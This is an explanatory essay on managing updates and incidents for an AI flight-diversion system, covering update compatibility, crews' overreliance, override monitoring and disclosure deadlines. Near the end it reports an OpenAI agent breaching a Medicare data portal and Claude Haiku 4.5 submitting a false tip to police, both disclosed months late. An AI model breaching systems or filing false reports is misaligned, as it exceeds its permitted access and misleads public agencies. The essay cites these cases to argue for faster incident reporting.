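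People who work with a system for months learn where it goes wrong. An update can make that knowledge useless, even if the new version is more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measured how compatible a new version is with users' experience of the old one:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

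Suppose the old diversion system was right in 170 of 200 cases. Most of its 30 errors involved short runways, and crews had learned to check for those, so they caught 20 of them. If they also followed all the correct proposals, they made the right choice in 190 cases, or 95%.

The new version is right in 180 cases. It fixes 27 of the old errors but makes 17 new ones in cases the old version got right. It is still right in 153 of those 170 cases, so its compatibility is 90%. Crews catch only two of the new errors, because they don't check for mistakes the system never used to make. They also catch two of the three remaining old errors, so they make the right choice in 184 cases, or 92%. The update has made the system five percentage points more accurate but lowered the accuracy of the crews' decisions by three points.

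Bansal and colleagues found in experiments that a more accurate update could hurt the performance of people working with the system. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, meaning updates that avoid new errors on cases the old version got right. They proposed a training method that penalises these new errors more heavily, so that a developer can choose how much accuracy, if any, to give up for compatibility.

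When a developer updates the system, it should list the kinds of cases in which the new version makes errors that the old one didn't, rather than just report "improved accuracy". It should give the airline time to train crews on these cases before the change takes effect. It should also tell the airline about changes to the explanations. If "landing margin" used to mean the margin on a dry runway and now allows for rain, a pilot who hasn't been told will misread it.

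The airline should also be able to refuse or postpone an update. That is difficult if the tablet uses a language model that another company can alter or withdraw, so the contract should fix the version, specify how long it will stay available, and require new tests before any replacement. But if a fault needs urgent repair, such as the old version sending aircraft to closed runways, the airline should install the new version at once and warn crews that testing is incomplete.

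### Watching overrides and reporting incidents

Once the system is in service, the number of proposals that crews reject is an early sign of trouble, but a low number may mean either that the proposals are good or that crews have stopped checking them. The airline therefore needs a panel to review a sample of the proposals afterwards.

The panel's findings and the rejection rate together give a minimum for overreliance. If the panel finds that 5% of proposals were unsound, and crews rejected only 2% of all proposals, crews must have followed at least three in every five unsound ones. The true figure is higher if some of the rejected proposals were sound. A sudden rise in rejections at one airport might point to bad data there, and a rise after an update might point to a new kind of error.

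The airline shouldn't use these numbers to rate individual captains. A captain who knows that rejections count against them will accept more proposals, and the airline will lose its warning sign. The airline will also have taken back the authority to override that it promised its captains.

When a developer discovers a serious fault, it has to tell people quickly, but disclosure can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

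In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Such a delay can include both the time before the developer notices an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. A rule that gives the developer 72 hours after it discovers an incident limits only the time after discovery, and rewards a developer that doesn't look very hard. A contract should therefore also say how soon the developer must review its records. The Australian government and the police could be affected without being customers, so guaranteeing them notice would have taken a law or a public commitment rather than a contract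 between the developer and its customers.

For the diversion system, the airline might require the developer to check its records daily and to report, within 24 hours of the first sign, any fault that could affect a landing, even if the developer doesn't yet know the cause. Waiting for a full explanation would be a mistake, because crews can protect themselves without one. Before their next flight, they need a message that tells them what to do, such as "Runway notices may be missing. Call the airport before you accept a proposal."
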